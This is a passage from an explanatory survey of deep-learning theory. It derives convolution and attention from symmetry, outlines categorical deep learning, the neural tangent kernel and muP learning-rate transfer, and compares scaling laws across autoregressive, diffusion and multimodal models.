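In a small example of the method, three grey pixels, $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are arranged in a ring, so the last is next to the first. A linear layer multiplies them by a three-by-three matrix $W$, which has nine free weights. The shift $S$ moves every value one place along, from $(x_0,x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_2,x_0,x_1)$. Equivariance requires that shifting before the layer gives the same result as shifting after it, so $WS=SW$.

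Comparing the two sides entry by entry gives $W_{u+1,v+1}=W_{u,v}$, with the numbering wrapping around after 2. Each weight must equal the one diagonally below it to the right. Three weights remain:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}a&b&c\\ c&a&b\\ b&c&a\end{pmatrix}$$

Every output is now $a$ times the pixel, plus $b$ times its neighbour on one side and $c$ times its neighbour on the other. This is a convolution, which slides one small filter across the whole image. Bronstein and colleagues state the general result that a matrix commutes with the shift if and only if it has this repeating diagonal form. Computer vision researchers had used convolution for decades, but here it follows from the single requirement that the matrix commute with the shift.

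Suppose the layer must commute with every reordering of the pixels. Swapping pixels 1 and 2 must then leave the output at pixel 0 unchanged, so its two neighbours need the same weight and $b=c$. That leaves two weights, one for the pixel itself and one for all the others. Equivalently, each output is a weighted sum of the pixel's own value and the average of all the pixels.

The reduction is much larger for real pictures. A linear layer on a 512-by-512 grey image has about 69 billion free weights. Shift equivariance, with the edges wrapped around, leaves 262,144. But choosing too large a symmetry group removes information that the task needs. Full permutation equivariance still leaves only two weights, and such a layer is useless for most pictures because it ignores which pixels are next to each other.

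Convolutional networks in practice use far fewer than 262,144 weights per filter. To explain this, Bronstein and colleagues add a second principle, scale separation, under which a network first combines nearby values and then processes larger structures in later layers. A filter that covers only a pixel and its eight neighbours has nine weights, whatever the size of the picture.

### Attention and the need for position

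The permutation case becomes more useful when the elements have relations. In a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as links, the numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, so renumbering them should not affect the result. A message-passing layer meets this requirement because each node combines one vector from each neighbour using an operation that ignores order, such as a sum, then uses the result to update its own vector.

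Self-attention, the central operation of the transformer, fits the same scheme. Bronstein and colleagues write it as

$$h_u=\phi\Big(x_u,\ \sum_v a(x_u,x_v)\,\psi(x_v)\Big)$$

where $x_u$ is the vector at node $u$, $\psi$ turns each node's vector into a message, $a$ computes how much weight that message gets, and $\phi$ performs the update. In a transformer every token is a neighbour of every other. If all the messages had equal weight, each token would receive the same sum and learn nothing about its relation to the others. The weights therefore have to depend on the content of the two tokens, and in this way the network infers a graph of connections that nobody supplied.

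The same equation shows why a transformer needs position information. Reordering the tokens leaves the sums unchanged and only reorders the outputs. "The cube is on the ball" and "the ball is on the cube" contain the same words, so without position information the network would compute the same vector for "cube" in both, however it was trained. Ignoring order is an advantage in some tasks. For example, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, left position information out of a transformer whose tokens were the faces of three-dimensional objects, because the faces have no natural order.

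A causal mask also breaks the symmetry, because later tokens can draw on more predecessors than earlier ones. An autoregressive model therefore gets some information about order from its mask, whereas a diffusion language model without a causal mask must get all of it from position information. This is a small prediction about two of the four kinds of system.

The theory is less successful at predicting which architecture will work best. Based on symmetry alone, the convolutional U-Net would be the better choice for images, but DiT replaced it with a transformer, which has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

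### Whether built-in symmetry helps at scale

Instead of building a symmetry into the architecture, developers can use data augmentation, adding rotated or shifted copies of the training examples so that the network learns the symmetry. Bronstein and colleagues cite a proof that this needs more examples than an equivariant architecture does. Many developers have chosen augmentation anyway. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, dropped the equivariant architecture of AlphaFold 2, and *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) lists several later models of molecules and materials that did the same. All are transformers, and the symmetries in their tasks include those that preserve angles, which transformers learn efficiently, according to the paper.

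Augmentation makes networks more equivariant. *SEIS* (2026) introduces a score for how well a network's representations preserve geometric transformations, and found that training with augmented images raised the equivariance score from about 0.45 to about 0.62. Whether learned symmetry is good enough depends on how each approach improves with more data and compute, and two studies have measured this.

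Brehmer and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections. Both predicted the motion of three to ten colliding objects from two successive snapshots. The equivariant model had roughly half the standard one's loss at every training budget tested, from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. According to their fitted curves, the standard model's loss is about 2.3 times the equivariant model's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest, but the exponents are too uncertain to tell whether the gap is closing. Data augmentation eliminated the equivariant model's advantage on small data sets, provided the standard transformer trained on the same examples thousands of times.

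Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a larger benefit. Their networks predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom. Rotating the molecule should leave the energy unchanged and rotate the forces with it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four message-passing architectures on up to 34 million examples and fitted the loss to a power law in compute, $L\propto C^{-\gamma}$, where a larger $\gamma$ means the loss falls faster as compute increases.

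| Network | How it handles rotation | Exponent $\gamma$ | Fall in loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | No constraint | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Carries vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Carries more detailed geometric quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

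Because the exponents differ, the gap grows as compute increases. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also added a penalty to the loss whenever the plain network's predictions failed to rotate correctly. Training then took about six times as much compute, and the compute exponent did not change. In a separate test with only 1% of the data and 100 passes through it, augmentation prevented overfitting, but the plain network continued to fall further behind eSEN.

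The comparison by Brehmer and colleagues is better controlled because both of their models are transformers of similar design, whereas the four networks in the table differ in more than symmetry. For instance, GemNet-OC improves faster than EGNN even though it carries no rotating vectors, perhaps because its messages depend on four atoms at once. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh provide cleaner evidence, since they changed only the level of geometric detail that eSEN carries and its exponent rose.

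So built-in symmetry can still help with large data sets, but it is unclear whether the benefit is a constant factor or one that grows. Hardware also complicates the choice, because two models with the same nominal compute could differ tenfold in actual training time in the study by Brehmer and colleagues. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that their ranking held when they measured training time as well. Both studies were far below commercial scale. Brehmer and colleagues used at most about a millionth of the compute that a leading language model used in 2024, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh limited each model to what fits on one graphics processor. They also left out ordinary transformers, which proved unstable on their task.

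Whether to build exact symmetry into architectures was still unsettled in August 2026. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes a move towards relaxing or dropping exact symmetry, and cites work suggesting that it may hinder scaling. Contrary to a common intuition, the tutorial reports that built-in equivariance often makes performance improve faster as data grow, while data augmentation can be more accurate when data are scarce. It calls for more systematic comparisons of the two.

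We can learn little about language models from these results. Rotation is an exact symmetry of molecules and colliding objects, and researchers know this before training starts. Text has no obvious symmetry like this, because reordering words changes the meaning and a paraphrase usually changes it slightly.

### From groups to categories

Many useful operations are not symmetries. A route-finding program that compares a path of 4 km with one of 7 km keeps the 4 and discards the 7, and nobody can recover the 7 from the result. Every member of a group has an inverse, so no group can contain this step. Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues give this as one reason to move from group theory to category theory in *Position: Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures* (2024).

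They also want to close a gap between two ways of describing a network. Geometric deep learning specifies constraints that the network must satisfy, while programming tools such as PyTorch specify the operations it performs. It is often hard to get from a constraint to working code, or to tell from code which constraints hold.

A category consists of objects and arrows between them, where arrows that meet end to end combine into a single arrow. For example, the objects could be types of data and the arrows could be functions. An arrow need not have an inverse, so two routes between objects can be compared even if their steps can't be reversed.

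Their central concept is the monad algebra homomorphism, which is easier to understand through the case of a group. A monad is a systematic way to build formal expressions from data, together with a rule for flattening nested expressions. For a group, an expression is a pair $(g,x)$, meaning "transformation $g$, still to be applied to $x$". The nested expression "apply $g$ to the result of applying $h$ to $x$" flattens to the single pair $(gh,x)$. An algebra for the monad supplies the missing step and carries out the transformation, turning $(g,x)$ into $g\cdot x$. A homomorphism is a function $f$ from one algebra to another for which the order of work makes no difference, so that transforming and then applying $f$ gives the same result as applying $f$ and then transforming:

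$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

This is the same equivariance condition that geometric deep learning already had, restated in categorical terms. Gavranović and colleagues work through a two-pixel example, in which the equation requires the weights to form a symmetric matrix with two free values. The only way to shift two pixels is to swap them, which is also the only way to permute them, so convolution and the permutation layer differ only on rings of three or more pixels.

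The new results come from replacing the group with another structure. A list is either empty or consists of a first element $a$ followed by a shorter list $t$. A function that respects this structure must satisfy two equations:

$$f(\text{empty})=r_0,\qquad f(a,t)=r_1(a,f(t))$$

If $r_0=0$ and $r_1$ is addition, the function adds up the list, so $(2,5,1)$ gives $2+(5+(1+0))=8$. Once we choose $r_0$ and $r_1$, only one function satisfies the equations. If $r_0$ is a learned starting state and $r_1$ is a small neural network that takes one element and the current state and returns a new state, the function is a recurrent network. Recurrent networks process a sequence one element at a time and were common in language processing before the transformer. This one starts at the end of the list and works towards the front.

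A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step. Gavranović and colleagues treat weights as an explicit input to each function and prove from their axioms that weights can be copied, which sharing them requires. Their account extends geometric deep learning, which mostly derives single linear layers, to whole non-linear networks. They treat trees in the same way, which gives networks that combine the parts of a sentence according to its grammar. They also treat Mealy machines, which take an input, return an output and move to a new state. An agent's loop has the same form, with a tool's reply as the input and the next call as the output.

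### How far "all architectures" extends

The framework does more than redescribe every architecture in one language when its constraints leave few options, as with the three pixels or the shared weights of a recurrent network.

The symmetry approach is weaker on the transformer, the architecture that matters most here, because it doesn't explain why attention should be preferred to other permutation-equivariant operations. Simple averaging and every other form of message passing are permutation equivariant too. Bronstein and colleagues suggest that attention became more popular than general message passing because it uses less memory and is easier to interpret, but neither advantage follows from symmetry. The categorical approach also requires researchers to choose a category, as the symmetry approach requires them to choose a group, and Gavranović and colleagues acknowledge that their results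 depend on that choice.

Part of the mathematics is also unfinished. Gavranović and colleagues show how particular cells, such as the recurrent cell, unroll into complete networks. They conjecture, but do not prove, that descriptions of a single cell and of the unrolled network are equivalent in general once weights are included. They also hypothesize that their approach could lead to networks that can learn only functions with correct data types, or networks that produce verifiably correct arguments.

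The most serious limit of a theory of architecture is that it describes a network but not how the network is trained or used. Dimple, the diffusion captioning system, made more language errors in one decoding order than in the other, and a theory of architecture cannot explain the difference because the network was the same in both runs. It also cannot distinguish a transformer trained to predict image tokens from one trained to remove noise, because it derives their layers in the same way.

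One reply is that the programme is meant for specifying and designing networks, so it shouldn't have to predict their errors. This is fair to Bronstein and colleagues, who explicitly set aside generative modelling and reinforcement learning. It is also fair to most of what Gavranović and colleagues claim, although their hope that the framework will lead to "verifiable AI" concerns behaviour. An architecture can guarantee some behaviour, since a network that is equivariant by construction stays equivariant whatever weights it learns. But this kind of guarantee doesn't cover an image generator's error of putting the ball on top of the cube, because the same architecture with better weights might draw the picture correctly.

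Categorical work on machine learning also covers more than architecture. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (Crescenzi, 2024) surveys research that represents the model, the loss, the optimiser and the learning rate as connected parts, with information flowing forwards to make a prediction and backwards to adjust the weights. Such a description would at least distinguish a next-token model from a denoising model with identical layers. To predict how their errors differ, a theory would also need to account for what each model learns from its data. Theorems about how very wide networks train, which cover almost any architecture, are one approach to that problem.

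## Networks of unlimited width

The width of a layer is the number of neurons in it, or the number of channels if the layer is convolutional. Nobody can track billions of weights individually, but averages over very many neurons can be predictable even when each neuron is random, much as a gas has a steady pressure although its molecules move erratically. Theorists therefore study the infinite-width limit, a simpler mathematical object that a network approaches as its layers grow wider. The first limit they solved covers almost every architecture, but networks in it never change their internal representations during training. A later limit allows representations to change, and engineers can use it to set up large training runs from small ones.

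### The neural tangent kernel

A training step on one example also changes the network's output on other examples. The neural tangent kernel measures how much. For a network $f$, it is the inner product of two gradients taken with respect to the weights:

$$K(x,x')=\langle\nabla f(x),\nabla f(x')\rangle$$

The kernel $K(x,x')$ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two gradients. The kernel is large when the outputs for $x$ and $x'$ depend on the same weights in the same way. A small training step on $x$ with learning rate $\eta$ (the step size) changes the output for $x'$ by about $-\eta\,\chi\,K(x,x')$, where $\chi$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for $x$.

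A very small network shows why the kernel settles down as width grows. It takes in one number and has $n$ hidden neurons:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i w_i x$$

All the weights $a_i$ and $w_i$ start as random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The derivative with respect to $a_i$ is $w_i x/\sqrt n$, and the derivative with respect to $w_i$ is $a_i x/\sqrt n$, so

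$$K(x,x')=xx'\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^2+w_i^2\right)$$

Each squared weight is 1 on average, so each bracket is 2 on average, and the kernel tends to $2xx'$ as the width $n$ grows. For the inputs 1 and 3, that is 6. At finite width, the value varies from one random start to another. Its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt n$ times the mean, or 10% of the mean at width 100 and 1% at width 10,000.

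The kernel also stays nearly constant during training because the weights barely move. At width 10,000, 20,000 small changes add up, so a typical weight has to move by only about 0.005 to raise $f(1)$ by 1, compared with a typical starting size of 1.

Once the kernel is constant, training becomes a linear equation with an exact solution. For squared error and very small steps,

$$f_t-f^*=e^{-\eta Kt}\,(f_0-f^*)$$

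where $f_t$ lists the outputs on the training examples at time $t$, $f^*$ lists the correct answers, and $K$ is the table of kernel values for every pair of examples. The error shrinks at different speeds along different patterns in the data, namely the eigenvectors of $K$. A pattern with eigenvalue 10 falls to a tenth of its initial error in a tenth of the time that a pattern with eigenvalue 1 needs. Since the architecture determines the kernel, this connects the design of a network to what it learns quickly, which the symmetry theories could not do.

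### What "any architecture" covers

Jacot and colleagues proved these results in 2018 for fully connected networks. Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, extended the first half, the convergence of the kernel at random initialisation, to what he calls "any architecture". The term covers any network whose forward pass and gradient computation consist of matrix multiplications and nonlinear functions, including any combination of fully connected, recurrent, convolutional and graph layers with skip connections, pooling, normalisation and attention. Transformers and the convolutional networks common in image generation both qualify.

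A tensor program is a network's computation written in those basic operations. When the layers are wide, the entries of each activation vector behave roughly like independent draws from one distribution, so tracking that distribution from step to step is enough. In a plain network, each weight matrix contributes to the kernel a product of two averages, one from the activations and one from the gradients.

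The gradient computation reuses the weight matrices of the forward pass, so the two averages are not obviously independent. Researchers had often assumed they were. Yang proved that this assumption gives the right kernel if the output layer's weights have mean zero, are independent of all the others, and appear nowhere else in the network. He also constructed a case that violates this condition, where the assumption gives a wrong answer.

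Yang and Littwin (2021), in *Tensor Programs IIb*, proved the second half for the same architectures. As width grows, the kernel stays at its initial value throughout training, and the outputs follow kernel gradient descent, the discrete version of the linear equation. Their proof assumes a particular scaling of the weights, like the factor $1/\sqrt n$ in the small network above, and keeps the depth, the data and the number of training steps fixed while the width goes to infinity.

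The universality holds for the network and its training, but the theorems do not cover the sampling procedure or any loop around the network. Diffusion and autoregressive transformers both have a kernel, though the kernels differ in detail.

### Frozen features and how to unfreeze them

In the small network, the hidden neurons compute $w_i x$. If the weights $w_i$ move by 0.005 at width 10,000 and by less at greater widths, these values don't change in the limit of infinite width. The network fits its training data by making tiny adjustments to random features and never learns new ones.

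Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, call the lack of feature learning a "fatal weakness" of the kernel theory as a model of real networks. Pretraining a language model is useful largely because the model acquires representations that help with later tasks, but in the kernel limit the pretrained representations are essentially the same as random ones. They illustrate this with Word2Vec, an early method that gives every word a vector so that similar words get similar vectors. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states were randomly mixed. In networks that could learn features, the cities separated from the states, and more clearly as width increased.

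Hidden neurons can respond to the data even in the infinite-width limit if the network is scaled differently. If the factor $1/\sqrt n$ in the small network is replaced with $1/n$ and the learning rate is multiplied by $n$, the output at the start is close to zero. Raising $f(1)$ from 0 to 1 in a single step then changes a typical weight by about 0.5, whatever the width. The kernel, adjusted for the new learning rate, moves from 6 to 7.5 for the inputs 1 and 3.

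The output scale matters in narrow networks too. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. With a small multiplier on the output, the neurons turned towards the directions of the three neurons in the smaller network. They hardly moved when the multiplier was 300 times as large, although the loss still fell. Theorists call the first kind of training "rich" and the second "lazy".

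Yang and Hu classified the ways of scaling a network with its width by three kinds of exponent, which control the multiplier on each weight, the size of its random starting value and the learning rate. Some choices make training unstable, and others prevent the output from changing. They proved that with any other choice, in the limit of infinite width, either the features evolve or training follows kernel gradient descent, but not both. The default settings in common software lead to the kernel limit once the learning rate is low enough for stability, although networks of ordinary width do learn features with those settings. Yang and Hu's alternative is the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, which lets every layer change as much as it can without making training unstable.

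They computed the μP limit exactly for Word2Vec and for a test of learning handwritten characters from a few examples. On both tasks, the μP limit outperformed the kernel limit and finite networks, and the finite networks approached its performance as they grew wider. Kernels are still useful, however. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to lazy training, perhaps because the pretrained features need little change.

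### Setting the learning rate on a small model

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that developers choose before training. A poor choice wastes computation or makes training diverge, but trying many values on a large model is too expensive. With standard scaling, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so the best value for a small model is too high for a large one. With μP, the best value stays nearly constant, so developers can find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one, a procedure called μTransfer.

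μP divides the hidden layers' learning rate by the width when the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) is Adam, the most common one. A developer who finds a good base rate at width 288 keeps it at width 1,152, where the hidden layers' actual rate is four times smaller.

The best-known early demonstration, in 2022, used a GPT-3-type language model. Its developers tuned a model with 40 million weights on 6 billion tokens and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, according to Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP*. If computation is proportional to weights times tokens, each trial took about one eight-thousandth as much as the final run.

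Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the rule also holds for diffusion models, which have extra components for text and noise level and a different training objective. They proved that four widely used diffusion transformers can be written as tensor programs, so the μP formulas for language models apply unchanged. In their tests with DiT on 256-by-256 images, the same base learning rate was generally best across widths, batch sizes and training lengths, as long as none of these was too small.

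They also trained three large models with transferred settings:

- **DiT-XL-2** passed the original's best image quality after 2.4 million steps instead of 7 million. This doesn't isolate the benefit of μP, because the original's learning rate may simply have been too low.
- **PixArt-α**, with 610 million weights, beat the original after a search that cost 5.5% of one full training run. On a test of how well pictures match their prompts it scored 0.26 against 0.15, but the original had got worse late in training. At an earlier point the scores were 0.23 and 0.20.
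- **MMDiT**, with 18 billion weights, took its settings from 80 trials on a model a hundredth of its size. The search cost 14.5% of one full run, whereas human experts had spent about five full runs tuning the baseline. In 22,500 human checks, its pictures matched the prompt 71.5% of the time, against 70.3% for the experts' version.

The MMDiT result is the most convincing because the baseline was carefully tuned. Quality improved slightly, and the saving in computation was large. The result is also good evidence that a theorem about training can extend from one kind of system to another. The rule for changing the learning rate with width carries over, but the rate itself does not. MMDiT's best rate was about a quarter of that for DiT and PixArt-α, and the theory did not predict the difference.

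Many recent language models use mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (August 2025) still described extending μP to these layers as an open challenge. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) reports successful hyperparameter transfer when the fraction of active experts stays fixed. If the router activates 8 of 64 experts for each token and spreads the tokens evenly, each expert trains on an eighth of the tokens, while the attention layers train on all of them. Changing the fraction changes the balance between experts and attention layers, so, according to the paper, hyperparameters are not expected to transfer from one fraction to another. Its experiments partly confirm this.

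Training length also limits μTransfer. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that it helps mainly early in training, and that longer runs also require changes to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. As for size, *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (October 2026) cites tests on pure transformers of up to 10 billion weights. Large commercial models have hundreds of billions, so any public evidence for μP at that scale is thin.

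### Are real networks approximations to infinite ones?

Many theorists believe that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. They compare it to calculations, like those used for weather, that divide space and time into a grid, where a finer grid gives a smaller error but takes more computation. A finite network would generally perform worse than its infinite limit but would need less data, memory and time. The Word2Vec networks that improved as they approached the μP limit are consistent with this hypothesis.

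The hypothesis would be false if someone showed that finite size brings a general benefit that nothing else can provide. This would be hard to show, because a defender could always propose another way to get the same benefit in an infinite network. The hypothesis also depends on which limit one means. The kernel limit is a poor candidate because it lacks the feature learning seen in real networks. There is also more than one way to take the limit of infinite depth. As layers are added, one can shrink each layer's contribution in proportion to $1/\text{depth}$ or to $1/\sqrt{\text{depth}}$, and transformers trained in these two ways converge to different solutions. Simon and colleagues say it is unclear which of the two matters more.

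### Why the limit does not explain transfer

Even if the best learning rate converges to a fixed value as width grows, the theorems don't specify how wide a small model must be to reveal that value. According to *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), this convergence had no formal proof for networks of several layers until recently. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) cites a proof for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions, and identifies longer training as a major remaining difficulty.

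Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out what else is needed. Suppose that at width $n$ the best achievable loss is still about $n^{-\alpha}$ above its limit, and the best learning rate is about $n^{-\beta}$ away from its own. Near the optimum, the penalty for a wrong learning rate grows with the square of the error, so transfer costs about $n^{-2\beta}$ in loss. They proved that tuning a small model beats tuning the large one directly, for the same computing budget, exactly when

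$$\beta>\alpha/2$$

In the language-model experiment, $\alpha$ was about 0.52, so widening a network sixteenfold cuts the loss gap by a factor of about 4.2. For transfer to be worthwhile, the error in the learning rate has to fall by a factor of more than about 2.1.

μP alone does not guarantee this. In one test, a network with a single hidden layer learned to tell whether a point lies inside a ball in 64 dimensions. The best learning rate kept drifting as width increased, and its estimated speed of convergence gave transfer no advantage. In another, the best rate found at widths up to 8,192 became clearly wrong for wider networks. A developer who had checked every width up to that point would have seen no warning.

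Transfer worked much better in small Llama-style transformers. With Adam, a learning rate tuned at width 128 was nearly optimal at every greater width tested, up to 2,048. Ghosh and colleagues suggest a possible reason, having split each weight update into directions and found that a few dozen per weight matrix accounted for most of the fall in loss. Progress in these directions was almost the same at every width and largely determined the best learning rate. Wider networks gained from the many remaining directions, which hardly affected the best rate.

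The learning rate transferred less well when the same transformers were trained with Muon, a newer optimiser that spreads progress over many more directions. The rate tuned at width 128 was a visibly worse choice at large widths. This supports the explanation, although the evidence is qualitative and the models were only four layers deep. Successful transfer therefore depends on the data and the optimiser as well as the infinite-width limit.

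### The data and the model's behaviour

The kernel theory can accurately predict a network's average error on new examples, but only when given the structure of the data. It does not explain why photographs or sentences have that structure. The limits with a fixed data set also cannot explain the power laws that relate loss to model size, because an infinitely wide network can fit such a set perfectly. Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs a theory of data alongside its theory of learning, and they list it among their open problems.

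μP likewise guarantees that features can change without identifying which features a network will learn. Simon and colleagues compare their kind of theory to physics and place it furthest from the "psychology" of a model, meaning its capabilities, personality and goals. The 18-billion-weight image generator shows the distance. The human checks included spatial relations, such as whether a cube is on a ball, and more than a quarter of all the checks failed. μP gave the developers a good learning rate at low cost, but it could not have told them which prompts the model would get wrong.

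## Scaling laws across kinds of data and model

Scaling laws describe how fast a network's loss falls as developers add weights, data and computation, which the infinite-width theorems do not cover. Researchers find these laws by training a range of small models, fitting a curve to their losses and extending the curve to larger models. Curves of much the same form fit losses on text, images and video.

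### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 autoregressive language models at DeepMind. They described the loss on new text as a sum of three terms:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable (many words could follow "the ball is"). The second term is the extra loss from having only $N$ weights, and the third from training on only $D$ tokens.

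The fit gave $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$. The team also built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For a model of that size the formula gives

$$1.690+\frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}}\approx1.690+0.083+0.163\approx1.94$$

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically assigned a probability of $e^{-1.94}$, or about one in seven, to the token that came next. According to the formula, doubling the data would lower the loss by about 0.03, and doubling the number of weights would lower it by about 0.02.

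Developers mainly use the formula to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. Training takes roughly $C=6ND$ arithmetic operations, and minimising the loss for a fixed $C$ gives

$$N_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad D_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about equal, the best number of weights and the best number of tokens both grow as the square root of the computation budget. With a hundred times the computation, the best model has ten times the weights and trains on ten times the tokens. The best number of tokens per weight therefore stays nearly constant, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows from the same equations. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per weight.

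The scaling law's constants are less certain than its form. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original constants fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded the exponents. Their fit gives $A=482$ and $\alpha=0.348$ for model size, $B=2085$ and $\beta=0.366$ for data, and a floor of $E=1.82$.

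For a model of Chinchilla's size this gives 1.97, about 2% higher. But because the floor is higher, the loss that further scaling could remove falls from 0.25 to 0.16. So two fits can give nearly the same loss for a model but different estimates of how much further scaling could reduce it. The re-fit also resolves a contradiction, because the original constants implied about 70 tokens per weight, while the re-fit implies about 20.

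Extrapolation has limits too. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the curve of best losses bends, so forecasts based on small models differ from those based on large ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to the runs in the same data that used less computation, then tested it on runs that used up to 50 times as much. The predictions got worse as the gap in computation widened.

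### Text, images, video and mathematics

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), published before Chinchilla, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues trained autoregressive transformers on images, video, image-caption pairs and generated mathematics problems. They compared the results with existing ones for text. In the new domains, the loss followed a power law plus a constant. The best model size grew with computation at nearly the same rate in every domain, with exponents from 0.64 to 0.75.

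As compute increased, the loss fell at different rates for different kinds of data. The compute exponent of the reducible loss, the part above the floor, was 0.19 for 8 by 8 pixel images, 0.10 for 32 by 32 pixel images, 0.14 for video and 0.17 for mathematics. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by 35% for the 8 by 8 images and by 21% for the 32 by 32 images.

Text seems to be an outlier, at 0.048, because its exponent describes the whole loss and not just the reducible part. Henighan and colleagues could not estimate a floor for text. If we use the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues and divide the budget optimally, the reducible loss for text falls with an exponent of about 0.18, in line with the other data. Exponents from different studies can be compared only if the fits treat the floor the same way.

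The shared exponent of about 0.7 for model size turned out to be too high. For a budget of $10^{21}$ operations, the best model size was 4.68 billion weights under the older law and 2.86 billion according to Hoffmann and colleagues. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one performed better. Later studies of images also found an exponent near 0.5. The agreement across data types in 2020 may therefore have come partly from a shared training recipe rather than a general property of learning.

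### Diffusion models and multimodal models

Researchers have since fitted similar laws to the other kinds of model. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models from scratch on text and images and used the Chinchilla formula unchanged. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) used it for diffusion models of text. In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a family of image-generating diffusion transformers with up to 2 billion weights, using μP to set the learning rate. *Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covered both images and video.

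All these studies found power laws. In the table, $a$ is the exponent in $N_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{a}$, so 0.5 means that weights and data should grow equally fast.

| System | $a$ | What changes | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive text | 0.51 | About 20 tokens per weight | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| Diffusion text | 0.50 | 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's rule | *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* |
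| Diffusion images | 0.50 | About 200 image tokens per weight | Chickering and colleagues |
| Diffusion images | 0.48–0.52 | Different architecture, similar split | Ge and colleagues |
| Diffusion video | 0.53–0.56 | Larger models favoured at high budgets | Ge and colleagues |
| Multimodal, early fusion | 0.53 | Floor ranges from 1.57 for captions to 2.22 for text | Shukor and colleagues |
| Multimodal, late fusion | 0.64 | More weights, fewer tokens | Shukor and colleagues |
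| Multimodal, mixture of experts | 0.36 | More tokens, fewer active weights | Shukor and colleagues |

The split is roughly even in most of the table, but the last two rows show that architecture can change it. The split for diffusion language models is also disputed. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), based on 510 training runs, concludes that model size should grow faster than in autoregressive laws.

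Data requirements differ more than the exponents do, though some of the difference may come from the units. An image token in the study by Chickering and colleagues covers 16 by 16 pixels, which has no fixed equivalent in words. Training their largest model at the recommended ratio takes about 400 billion such tokens, or 390 million pictures. With the same total computation, training a smaller image model on twice the recommended data per weight raised the loss by less than 0.5%, whereas modest overtraining made a set of language models substantially worse. Diffusion language models also gain more than autoregressive ones from rereading the same text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) fitted a constant for how slowly repeated data lose their value, and got about 513 for diffusion models and 32 for autoregressive models.

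The loss floor has a different origin in image diffusion. Many clean images could have produced the same very noisy image, so even a perfect network can only predict their average, and some squared error remains. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) therefore subtracts an estimate of this minimum before fitting the power law.

The most thorough comparison of diffusion and autoregressive language models is by Wang, He and colleagues (2026), who trained about 1,700 models of ten designs on the same text for *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. The scaling exponents all lay between 0.062 and 0.066, so the loss curves are almost parallel and differ mainly in height. At $10^{20}$ operations, standard masked diffusion needed 17.8 times as much computation as an autoregressive model to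 reach the same loss.

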